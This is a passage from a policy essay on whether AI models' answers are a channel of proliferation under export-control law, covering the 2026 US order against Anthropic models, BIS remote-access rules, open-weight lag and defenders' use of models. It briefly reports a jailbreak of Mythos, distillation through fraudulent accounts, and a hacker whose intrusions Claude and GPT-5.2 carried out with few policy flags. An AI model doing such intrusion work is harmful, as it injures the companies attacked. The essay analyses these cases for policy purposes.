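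*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) collects some competing accounts of the government's action. The government acted after another company reported a jailbreak of Mythos that alarmed officials. At least one security researcher who saw the work says it was defensive research, not a jailbreak. Other reporting, from a single source, suggested that officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

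The reason officials acted affects what the case means for the law. If they were worried about the jailbreak, they were trying to keep dangerous answers from foreign users. If the worry was distillation, they were trying to protect the model's general ability, and almost any long series of answers could have been a threat.

The order is hard to explain as a control on either the model's weights or its answers. Hoefer asks whether the export was the weights, the running of the model or the capability itself. Users never receive the weights. They do receive answers, but an order aimed at answers containing controlled information would have no reason to stop a French user from asking about baking. The government seems to have controlled the service itself, which is very close to what BIS had said in its advice on cloud computing that it could not do.

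The letter's phrase "any foreign national" is also broader than the usual deemed-export rule. Taken literally, it includes permanent residents, whom the EAR normally treat like citizens.

BIS may have relied on its power to send "is informed" letters, which tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product. HSF Kramer notes that BIS has used these letters more often in recent years, including with the chipmaker Nvidia. Such a letter takes effect without public comment and can stay private. But BIS would still have to identify something that the company exports and that the EAR cover.

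HSF Kramer suggests that cooperating with the government may have been a better strategy for Anthropic than going to court. The evidence for this is thin, because Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had sued the government by 24 June, arguing that losing the models had badly disrupted its business. Commerce relented six days later, and nothing public shows whether the suit played any part.

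HSF Kramer's account, from around the end of June, describes Legion's suit as recently filed and reports no ruling. Once the controls ended, the government could argue that there was nothing left for a court to order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, also exempts most of BIS's decisions from the usual process for challenging a federal agency, so Legion would have had a difficult case even if the models had still been switched off. A dismissal on either ground would not settle whether the June order was lawful.

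### Whose chips answered?

BIS's next major step was a rule on computing power, which took effect on 19 November 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States had for years restricted sales of its best AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could apparently rent the same chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions in this way.

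The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad when the sender knows that the centre gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. These companies, or their parent companies, have their headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A sender counts as knowing if it is aware that such access is very likely, so it cannot protect itself by not asking. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence to start using them for such customers.

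BIS measures computing power in units called total processing performance (TPP) and sets the threshold at 12 million. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this equals 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. That is a small data centre for an AI company.

The rule covers chips and applies only when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country, so it does not generally cover a Chinese company that asks a model a question. The National Law Review article points out that chips in an American data centre stay in the country, so the rule's text does not cover renting their computing power. If that is right, an American provider can answer a customer in Shanghai from a data centre in Virginia without a licence under this rule, though the provider's own terms may forbid it.

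The position is less clear if the provider answers from a data centre in Malaysia. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "remote access". According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also required to use remote access to train or supply models for the restricted companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule covers indirect access through an intermediary. An American developer that rents a Malaysian data centre and sells answers to a Chinese company might be such an intermediary.

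Even then, producing the answers would have to use enough computing power. Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude involved 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days. At 2,000 tokens each, that is about 15,000 tokens a second. Assuming one eight-chip server produces 1,000 tokens a second, the campaign would have needed about 15 servers, far below the threshold of 95. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Lambert assumed for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns, it would have needed between 74 and 185 servers, so it could have crossed the threshold. One person's questions would never come close, although the threshold applies to the combined use of all the restricted companies that a data centre serves.

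The provider would also have to know who the customers were, but the accounts in that campaign were allegedly fraudulent. The rule seems likely to apply to a large, open contract to supply a Chinese company with a model from abroad, and unlikely to apply to ordinary users or secret copying.

The rule also does not depend on what an answer contains. A restricted company's use of the chips counts toward the total whether it is for customer service or radar design. BIS exempted systems that only rank or recommend products and content, but not systems that generate anything new, so a chatbot would not qualify.

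Some lawyers doubt BIS had the authority for all of this. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access, which suggests BIS thought it needed new legislation. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already restricted some of these arrangements, a position Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

### The end of the control on weights

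The same rule removed the only EAR entry written specifically for AI models. That entry came from BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last week. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Exporting them to any country required a licence unless an exception applied, and BIS would normally have refused licences except for close partners such as Britain and Japan.

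The control had little practical effect. Most of the framework's requirements were due to start in May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce them. Even if the control had been in force, it would not have covered most answers, because they contain no weights.

By late November 2026, American export law had no special category for a frontier model's weights. It could still cover a model's answer if the answer had certain technical content, and BIS had shown in June that it was prepared to cut off access to a whole model by letter. Companies could not predict the next such letter from the published rules.

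### Copied answers and export law

Export-control law is hard to use against distillation because the answers a copier wants are mostly harmless. A worked solution to a competition problem does not explain how to make a controlled item. A million such solutions may make a rival's model much better, but export law classifies information by its content and has no obvious way to treat a million uncontrolled answers as one controlled export.

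NSTM-4, the April 2026 memorandum in which Michael Kratsios accused Chinese actors of industrial-scale copying, did not create a licence requirement. A White House adviser can set out policy and ask agencies to act, but such a requirement has to come from an agency with power under the export statutes. H.R. 8283, a House bill on the same problem, will lapse unless it becomes law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

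BIS also has a broader tool, the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that it considers a risk. Americans need a licence to send many of them anything the EAR cover, including unpublished technology for ordinary goods. If BIS listed a company for copying, a provider that knowingly served it would face much greater legal risk. Listing would affect a copier much less if it used other people's names. The Pentagon's 1260H list does not impose this licence requirement.

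### European and British rules

The European Union's main law on dual-use exports, Regulation 2021/821, is in some ways easier to apply to a chat product because it counts making controlled technology available electronically to someone outside the EU as an export. A European provider that let a user outside the EU retrieve controlled technology from its servers would have trouble arguing that this was not an export.

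The regulation also covers technical assistance, which includes advice, training and the "transmission of working knowledge or skills", almost a definition of know-how. The assistance can be electronic. It needs authorisation only if it relates to listed items and to certain uses, such as weapons of mass destruction, and only if the authorities have told the provider about that use. A provider that discovers the use without being told must notify the authorities. The regulation exempts public information and basic scientific research.

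The EU has no general equivalent of the deemed export, though its rules on technical assistance can apply to visitors who live outside the EU. A French company that answers a question from a Chinese student living in Lyon would not normally have exported anything.

Britain has similar rules, mainly in its Export Control Order of 2008. They cover the electronic transfer of controlled technology abroad and technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction, with an exception for information in the public domain. A British provider's liability for assistance would also depend largely on what it knew or what the government had told it. Both systems are therefore more lenient than the American one towards a company that a user has deceived, but also weak against a user who hides the purpose of a question, as anyone building a weapon presumably would.

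### Secrets made from public facts

The First Amendment to the US Constitution may limit all of these controls, because it protects speech and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before speaking. Neither of the two cases closest to the problem of a model's answer produced a final ruling on the main point.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish journalist Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from unclassified sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the article was secret even if the individual pieces of information in it were not, and a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, temporarily banned publication. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that few countries had the resources to build such a bomb. But he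 thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster, and that wrongly allowing publication could end in nuclear war.

The ban lasted about six months. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The magazine then published the article.

*Progressive* gives some support to the Law Reform Institute's claim that public facts can add up to controlled information, but the support is weak because the decision was one trial judge's preliminary order. Warren also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The EAR and ITAR have no such principle and exclude public information. The danger in *Progressive* was also a hydrogen bomb, and a court might be much less willing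 to suppress an answer about a machine tool.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the export rules themselves. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence because ITAR then treated encryption software as a munition. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The government moved most encryption from ITAR to the EAR during the case, and Bernstein won again.

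In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with him by two votes to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline for a final decision and no court to check them. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing took place. Hoefer writes that the encryption disputes settled that governments can control intangible code. That seems too strong, because the government lost at each stage and then changed the rules.

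Bernstein was also a person who wanted to publish his own work, and it is less clear whose speech a model's answer is. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A provider might have a stronger argument that it expresses itself through how it trains a model. American users could also claim a right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has recognised in other settings. Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights of their own, so a control limited to them would be easier to defend than one that covers foreign residents of the United States.

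The June order went further than either, since it led Anthropic to cut off Americans as well. If a court treated a model's answers as speech, the order would share the faults that the Ninth Circuit panel found in the encryption rules. An agency decided in private, gave what Anthropic says were no detailed reasons, and left no obvious way to appeal. A narrower licence requirement for technical data on a particular weapon, with a deadline for officials and a right to go to court, would be much more likely to survive.

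## Is this a separate channel of proliferation?

Export-control law does not fit AI models' answers well, partly because these answers resemble several older ways of passing on capability without quite matching any of them. Governments may need new controls if the answers are a new channel of proliferation, but may only need to adjust the rules on publishing and technical assistance if the answers are an old channel in a new form.

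Capability can also reach new owners when a scientist publishes a method, a government hires an expert, a thief copies a model's weights, or the developer releases them. A country can also import the chips it needs to train and run its own models.

| Route | What moves | Who can stop it | Can anyone undo it? | Who can see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Explicit knowledge | The author, the publisher or a court, before it appears | No | Anyone can see the text, but few readers leave a trace |
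| Hired expert | Skill and labour | The expert, the employer or a government | The labour can end, but pupils keep what they learned | Colleagues, border officials or spies, if they are looking |
| Stolen weights | The whole model, without the provider's filters | The developer, by guarding its computers | No | The developer, if it discovers the theft |
| Released weights | The whole model | The developer, before release | No | Everyone sees the release, but hardly anyone sees the use |
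| Exported chips | The means to train and run models | Manufacturers, dealers and governments | Partly, because buyers eventually need new chips | Sellers and customs officials, unless smugglers are involved |
| Answers from an interface | Explicit knowledge, finished products, labour and training data | The provider, at every question, or a government that orders it to | Future answers can stop, but users keep the old ones | The provider, if it checks its records |

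The author of a book or a set of model weights loses control of it once it is released. The provider of a public AI interface, like a hired expert, can still refuse to continue after answering many of a user's questions.

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) ranks access to a model on seven levels, from fully closed to fully open. Question-and-answer access is third from the bottom, well below downloadable weights. Brammer's working group of AI developers and researchers concluded that the risk of malicious use rises with the level of access, although this conclusion rests partly on expert judgment.

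That ranking assumes the weights stay where the developer put them. In February 2023 Meta began taking requests from researchers for access to its LLaMA model, planning to approve them case by case. A week later, the weights leaked online. Meta could not recall the copies, so its plan to limit access hardly mattered from then on.

### The case for a new channel

The Law Reform Institute argues in its Just Security article for treating a model's answers separately from its weights. A foreign adversary may get what it wants through an ordinary account, and no control on weights would prevent that.

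Unlike the theft of model weights, an answer from a public AI interface doesn't transfer a file. Neither does a hired consultant's advice over the telephone, yet governments have treated technical assistance as a form of proliferation since at least the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American, European and British export rules all cover some of it.

The institute next argues that an adversary would gain an "on-demand technical consultant" that can revise designs, find faults and tailor explanations to the user. It calls this a unique threat. Human experts have always done the same work, and good ones have built what they advise on. The laboratory trial in Boston provides little evidence that a mid-2025 model could replace such a person.

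A covert group has to find a human expert, pay them and trust them not to go to the police. A model that doesn't detect the purpose of a question will answer it for the price of a subscription. The model may therefore be the only source of advice that such a group dares to use, even if its advice is worse than an expert's.

Scale is a better argument for treating public AI interfaces as a separate channel. No earlier channel offered individual help to so many people at once. Books and videos also reach millions of people, but they are the same for everyone, and a tutor who adapts to each pupil can teach only a few. In 45 days, accounts linked to Alibaba allegedly had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. A human adviser who answered a question every five minutes for eight hours every day would need about 820 years to answer as many.

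Scale also makes the channel easier to close. A government would have to find a thousand human experts to stop them all from advising foreign clients, but an AI company can cut off every user of a model at once, as Anthropic did with two models after the June 2026 directive.

Controls on chips and model weights mostly do not cover the answers a model gives. A developer that cannot buy advanced chips can still query a model that runs on someone else's, and if it trains on the answers, it may need less computing power of its own. This is a gap in the controls, but it doesn't show that the channel is new, because the controls don't cover textbooks or visiting professors either.

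Answers from a model therefore resemble technical assistance that is cheap, anonymous and available to almost everyone. No earlier channel combined all three qualities, though each has precedents. This channel also differs in that a private company decides, for each question, whether the transfer goes ahead.

### What the provider can see

The Law Reform Institute also thinks answers from public models are unusually hard to trace. Controlled information has usually travelled through shipments, emails or meetings that investigators can find. A person who questions a public model leaves very little evidence that anyone outside the provider could find.

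The provider of a public AI interface can record every word of an exchange, along with the account and the time. Libraries have no record of what a reader learned from a book, and few private tutors keep transcripts of their lessons. In principle, this makes an interface one of the most visible routes in the table.

A hacking case shows how little the record of a user's sessions may reveal in practice. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes research by OALABS on a man who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He seems to have had little skill, and he often gave vague instructions and left the details to the model. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren blames this on the difficulty of telling criminal hacking from legitimate security work.

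The researchers learned about the attacks from the hacker's own files, which he kept on a compromised server. There was evidence outside the AI provider's records because he had to use the answers he received. Most serious projects are likely to leave such evidence, since a weapon requires materials and a cyber attack has a victim. But it may appear only after the harm, whereas the provider's records exist while there is still time to act.

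Much of what the hacker got was automated work on the providers' services, and the providers could have cut him off if they had recognised what he was doing. Uren doubts that cutting him off would stop him today, because he thinks the hacker could now get the same automation by running Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own machine.

### What does an interface add?

Uren's argument is about marginal risk, the risk that one source of capability adds beyond what other available sources already create. If a free download would help the hacker just as much, refusing him an account protects nobody. This is the most serious objection to treating public interfaces as a proliferation risk, because it can succeed even if the rest of the case against them is true.

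*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without the model and the defences already in place. The analyst next looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states what the analysis has assumed.

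Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of how people might misuse open-weight models and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They then made preliminary assessments of two threats and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because the models made such images much easier to produce and there was no good defence.

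Kapoor and colleagues ask what risk open-weight models add beyond that from closed models and older technology. They also allow other baselines, and they warn against assuming that a closed model is safer when its safeguards may not work. The same approach can show what risk a closed model's interface adds when open-weight models are already available.

In the hacker's case, the threat is one person of modest skill attacking poorly defended companies. Criminals did this before language models, and companies have the usual defences, such as fixing known flaws promptly. If Uren is right about Qwen 3.6, the closed models now add little, but this is his opinion, and nobody repeated the attacks with Qwen to test it. It also applies only to mid-2026. Open-weight alternatives were weaker in late 2025, when Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out, so the closed models probably added more then.

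The 2024 assessment of software flaws is out of date in the same way. At the time, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for such flaws with open-weight models. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.AI's open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This makes open-weight models look more dangerous and so reduces the risk that a closed model's interface adds.

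Judging each model against whatever is already available can understate the cumulative risk. Suppose ten models are released in turn, and each raises a novice's chance of success by a tenth over the best one before it. Each developer could say its model added little, yet together the ten would multiply the chance of success by about 2.6. An analyst using the framework can account for this by choosing an earlier baseline, but a developer defending a release has an incentive to choose the latest one.

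### How far behind are open-weight models?

How much risk an interface adds depends largely on how long open-weight models take to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured the lag in cyber attacks alone, for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

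AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks by themselves. One attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in cyber. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore seems to understate how far DeepSeek's model lags on long attacks. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because it can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking ability or the ability to carry out a long plan.

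Other estimates fall in a similar range. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. The report used data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task a model can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, but the report's figure is close to Epoch AI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer estimate for GLM-5.3. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the most recent estimate, based on how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

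| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | General ability, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, two models | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
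| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI thinks the cyber gap has narrowed, because its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025 put the gap at six to ten months. Barry's estimate is at the long end of that range, but the methods differ, so it doesn't show that the gap has grown again.

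The true lag may be longer than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the lag would be nearly eight. But people who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and poor hosting can lower a model's scores.

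Most of these figures also describe models running on large, expensive machines. The files for Kimi K3 are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top model on a widely used index, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. A lone user can pay a company to host a larger model, but that company could keep records and close the account, much as the original developer could. Someone who wants privacy may therefore have to run a weaker model on their own hardware. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within a year.

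### What a few months are worth

If a provider could perfectly exclude a dangerous group from its newest model, and open-weight models caught up in four months, the group would have to wait four months for an equivalent. That is a sixth of a two-year weapons project, and the group could spend the time on work that doesn't need the model. If an existing open-weight model could already do what the group needs, the exclusion wouldn't delay the group at all.

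This is a strong argument against restricting help that a year-old model could give, but a much weaker one against restricting an ability that has only just appeared. Closed models are the only source of that ability until open models catch up, and a new frontier ability appears every few months. A group that always had the newest closed model would therefore stay ahead of one that had to wait. Defenders can also use the delay to prepare.

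An average lag is a poor guide to how long any particular ability will take to spread. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat these jumps. Kimi K3, released three months later, was still significantly below the newest frontier models, according to UK AISI and CAISI. AISI also says its results support no conclusions about other fields, so they can't show how soon open-weight models will match closed ones in biology.

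The ability to advise on physical work may spread more slowly than general ability. Epoch AI tests models' reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly with 60 photographs of three builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. A novice who photographs a failed experiment relies on the model for some of the same visual reasoning, although laboratory work is very different from assembling furniture.

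The lag also depends on what providers do. If developers of open-weight models learn from closed models' answers, a provider that does nothing about copying may shorten the lag and then cite the short lag as proof that restrictions are useless. The size of this effect is uncertain, since the gains from copying seem to have been real but limited. Still, a four-month lag measured while copying was widespread may understate what the lag would be without copying.

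Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes AISI's result as a shrinking gap between a frontier that companies can control and a "lawless openly diffused frontier". Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if people fear open ones, but Clark's description of the difference in control is accurate. Uren concludes from the same trend that governments should put less effort into export bans and more into securing computer systems, on the assumption that everyone will eventually have a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. He may be right about the trend, but that doesn't settle what to do in the months before it happens.

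### New abilities or sensitive ones?

A government that wants to control AI models needs a test for deciding which ones. Hoefer, who works in government relations in Washington, contrasts two such tests. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether a model would let an adversary do materially more than it already could using other sources. Under a capability-based approach, a sensitive ability is enough to justify control, even if other models have it too.

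The first approach bases policy on marginal risk, and it would keep controls rare. The argument for it, according to Hoefer, is that controls on a widely available ability impose costs on American companies and their allies while denying little to a determined adversary. Export law already contains a version of this idea. The Law Reform Institute notes that BIS can remove or relax a control when comparable items are available from foreign sources, but has to assess them item by item. That suits machine tools better than models that can answer questions on thousands of subjects.

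The argument for the capability-based approach is that nobody can reverse the spread of an ability. By the time officials have proof that a model offers a new ability, people may already have used that ability. Hoefer thinks critics underrate this argument. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so this approach could cover almost all of them.

The two approaches give opposite answers about the June 2026 directive. Anthropic defended its models by saying that other public models could do the same things. If that was true, there was no reason to act against its models under an incremental test, but the defense was irrelevant under a capability-based test. Outsiders can't tell which test the government applied, if either.

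Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the broader approach because it is easier to administer. Officials applying an incremental test have to know what every serious rival model can do, including ones released last week. The disagreements over the lag show how hard that is, even for specialists. Officials applying a capability-based test only have to examine the model under review. CAISI already examines some models before release, but there is no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

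A capability-based rule would also apply unevenly. The US government can order an American provider to close an account, but it can't withdraw weights that a Chinese company has released. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary review scheme covered some closed models for cyber risk but apparently no open ones. A rule justified by how dangerous a capability is would then apply only to the models that someone can still monitor.

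The incremental test seems better in principle for public interfaces, since it ties the restriction to a benefit. Its weakness is the delay while officials gather evidence. A government could reduce that problem by controlling a sensitive new ability at first and lifting the control once open-weight models match it. On current figures, it would have to review each restriction every few months, much faster than export agencies usually work.

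### One name for two routes?

It makes practical sense to discuss people who learn from a model together with developers who train other models on its answers. Both send questions to the same service, and identity checks, account limits and records may catch either. A model trained this way can also pass know-how to people who can't use the original. If Kimi learned from Claude, someone Anthropic has banned can download Kimi and get some of Claude's ability without an account.

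A person planning an attack needs particular dangerous answers, so a filter that blocks them can work, whereas a company training a model mostly wants harmless answers in very large numbers. The company may not even get the dangerous abilities this way, if The Decoder is right that distillation helps explain why Kimi K3 is weak at developing cyberattacks.

The marginal-risk objection also applies much more strongly to people than to companies that copy models. A novice can often use an open-weight model instead of a closed one. For Moonshot or Z.AI, the best open-weight models are their own products or those of close rivals, so they can learn much more only from a closed model. A short lag between closed and open-weight models therefore weakens the case for refusing novices more than the case for stopping copiers.

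A shared name is harmful when people mistake evidence about one group of users for evidence about the other. Tens of millions of copied answers don't show whether a novice can grow cells, and the Boston trial gives a company no reason to worry less about a rival that has trained on its model. "Know-how transfer" describes the novice's case well. The immediate loss from copying is mostly commercial. Copying becomes proliferation, in the sense of spreading dangerous capability, only if the student model acquires a dangerous ability and someone who lacked that ability can use it.

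## What does broad access give, and what does restriction cost?

The main argument for broad access is that restricting a public interface also hinders people who use it to prevent harm, and many more whose work has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. These people vastly outnumber dangerous users, so the total loss can be large even if each of them loses only a little.

### Defenders use the same models

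When the American government's order shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, some of the loudest complaints came from people who protect computer systems. Within two days, more than 40 of them signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the group, which included people from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without "any real risk to justify it".

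Stamos thought the White House was alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a software flaw is real. An attacker can use one to plan a break-in, but a security team can also use it to work out how to protect the system. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn such a demonstration into a complete attack without human help. The signatories added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's other models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 could do what had alarmed the White House.

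The signatories' two complaints are in tension. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi could do the same work, defenders lost little when Fable 5 went offline. Losing Mythos 5 hurt them more because it can do things the other models can't, but only vetted organisations had access to it. The letter is therefore a better argument for giving vetted defenders the most capable models than for giving those models to everyone.

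Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and signed the letter, also asked the government to restore access within Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders. In July she argued more broadly that strict safeguards stop defenders and waste computing power while the flaws stay in the software for someone else to find. This matters most for small companies and volunteer programmers, who maintain a lot of important software and are unlikely to be on a list of trusted partners.

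Defenders have used these models to find many software flaws. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, Anthropic says that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In three weeks, customers also patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, through a product that any business customer could buy. That result supports broad access more directly than Mozilla's does, because the users didn't need an invitation.

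The best reply is that finding a flaw does not fix it. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about one in eight. In May, it had attributed a similarly low share partly to being early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public. That explanation is less convincing six months later, though some of the reports are recent. Others may be wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. Several maintainers had already told the company that they were overwhelmed, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

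These are Anthropic's figures about its own product. VulnCheck, a security company, complained in June that the public list had stood at 27 fixed vulnerabilities for nearly three weeks. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic lowered some of its totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates. But the list now names flaws that outsiders can check, in widely used programs such as OpenSSL and LibreOffice.

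A patch protects only the organisations that install it. The security company Eclypsium, quoting the annual data breach study by the American telecoms company Verizon, reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Software flaws have also overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in, at 31% of incidents against 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Defenders were falling behind before Mythos Preview existed, so a large number of newly discovered flaws may make the backlog worse.

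Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) complicates this reply by estimating that the mean time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw is minus seven days, so attackers often strike before there is a patch to install. Defenders cannot stop those attacks by patching faster, but they can by finding the flaws first. Slow patching is therefore a poor reason to keep the models from defenders. It is a reason to give them access before attackers, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. The Firefox attacks built with GLM-5.3 show that a model can now turn that hint into a working attack before users update.

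The argument that broad access helps defenders is strong for help with finding software flaws but weak for advanced help with dangerous viruses. Mozilla can send a fix to every copy of Firefox within days, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, and then people have to agree to take it. Models may speed up the early part of that work, and there is a good case for giving capable ones to researchers on vaccines and diagnostics. But the harm from a released virus would probably spread faster than any defence the same model helped to build.

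### Does science need open exchange?

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting military technology from university research. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell University concluded that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come from universities or open scientific communication.

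In 1985, President Reagan issued directive NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Under this policy, the products of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the work, and it should consider this before it awards the grant. The reasoning was that American security depends partly on scientific leadership, which depends on the free exchange of ideas.

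The directive ends with an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export-control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics were relieved by the directive but warned that it contained a loophole.

NSDD-189 also gives little protection to a chat product. Its definition of fundamental research leaves out industrial development and design, so it protects a university's published study of an AI model better than it protects the answers of a company's model. It also assumes that an official can judge a project before it starts, which nobody can do for an answer that a model writes seconds after a stranger asks for it.

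A dispute about bird flu tested the principle more severely than Soviet spying had. In autumn 2011, research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers about H5N1, a bird flu virus that is very dangerous to people. Both groups had produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people in flu research. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, recommended that the journals leave out details that would let others repeat the work. Its chair, Paul Keim, explained in *The NSABB Recommendations* that the board had judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits.

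The journals *Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle, on condition that the government find a way to send the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 decided that this was impractical, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. The remaining options were to publish the details openly or withhold them from nearly everyone.

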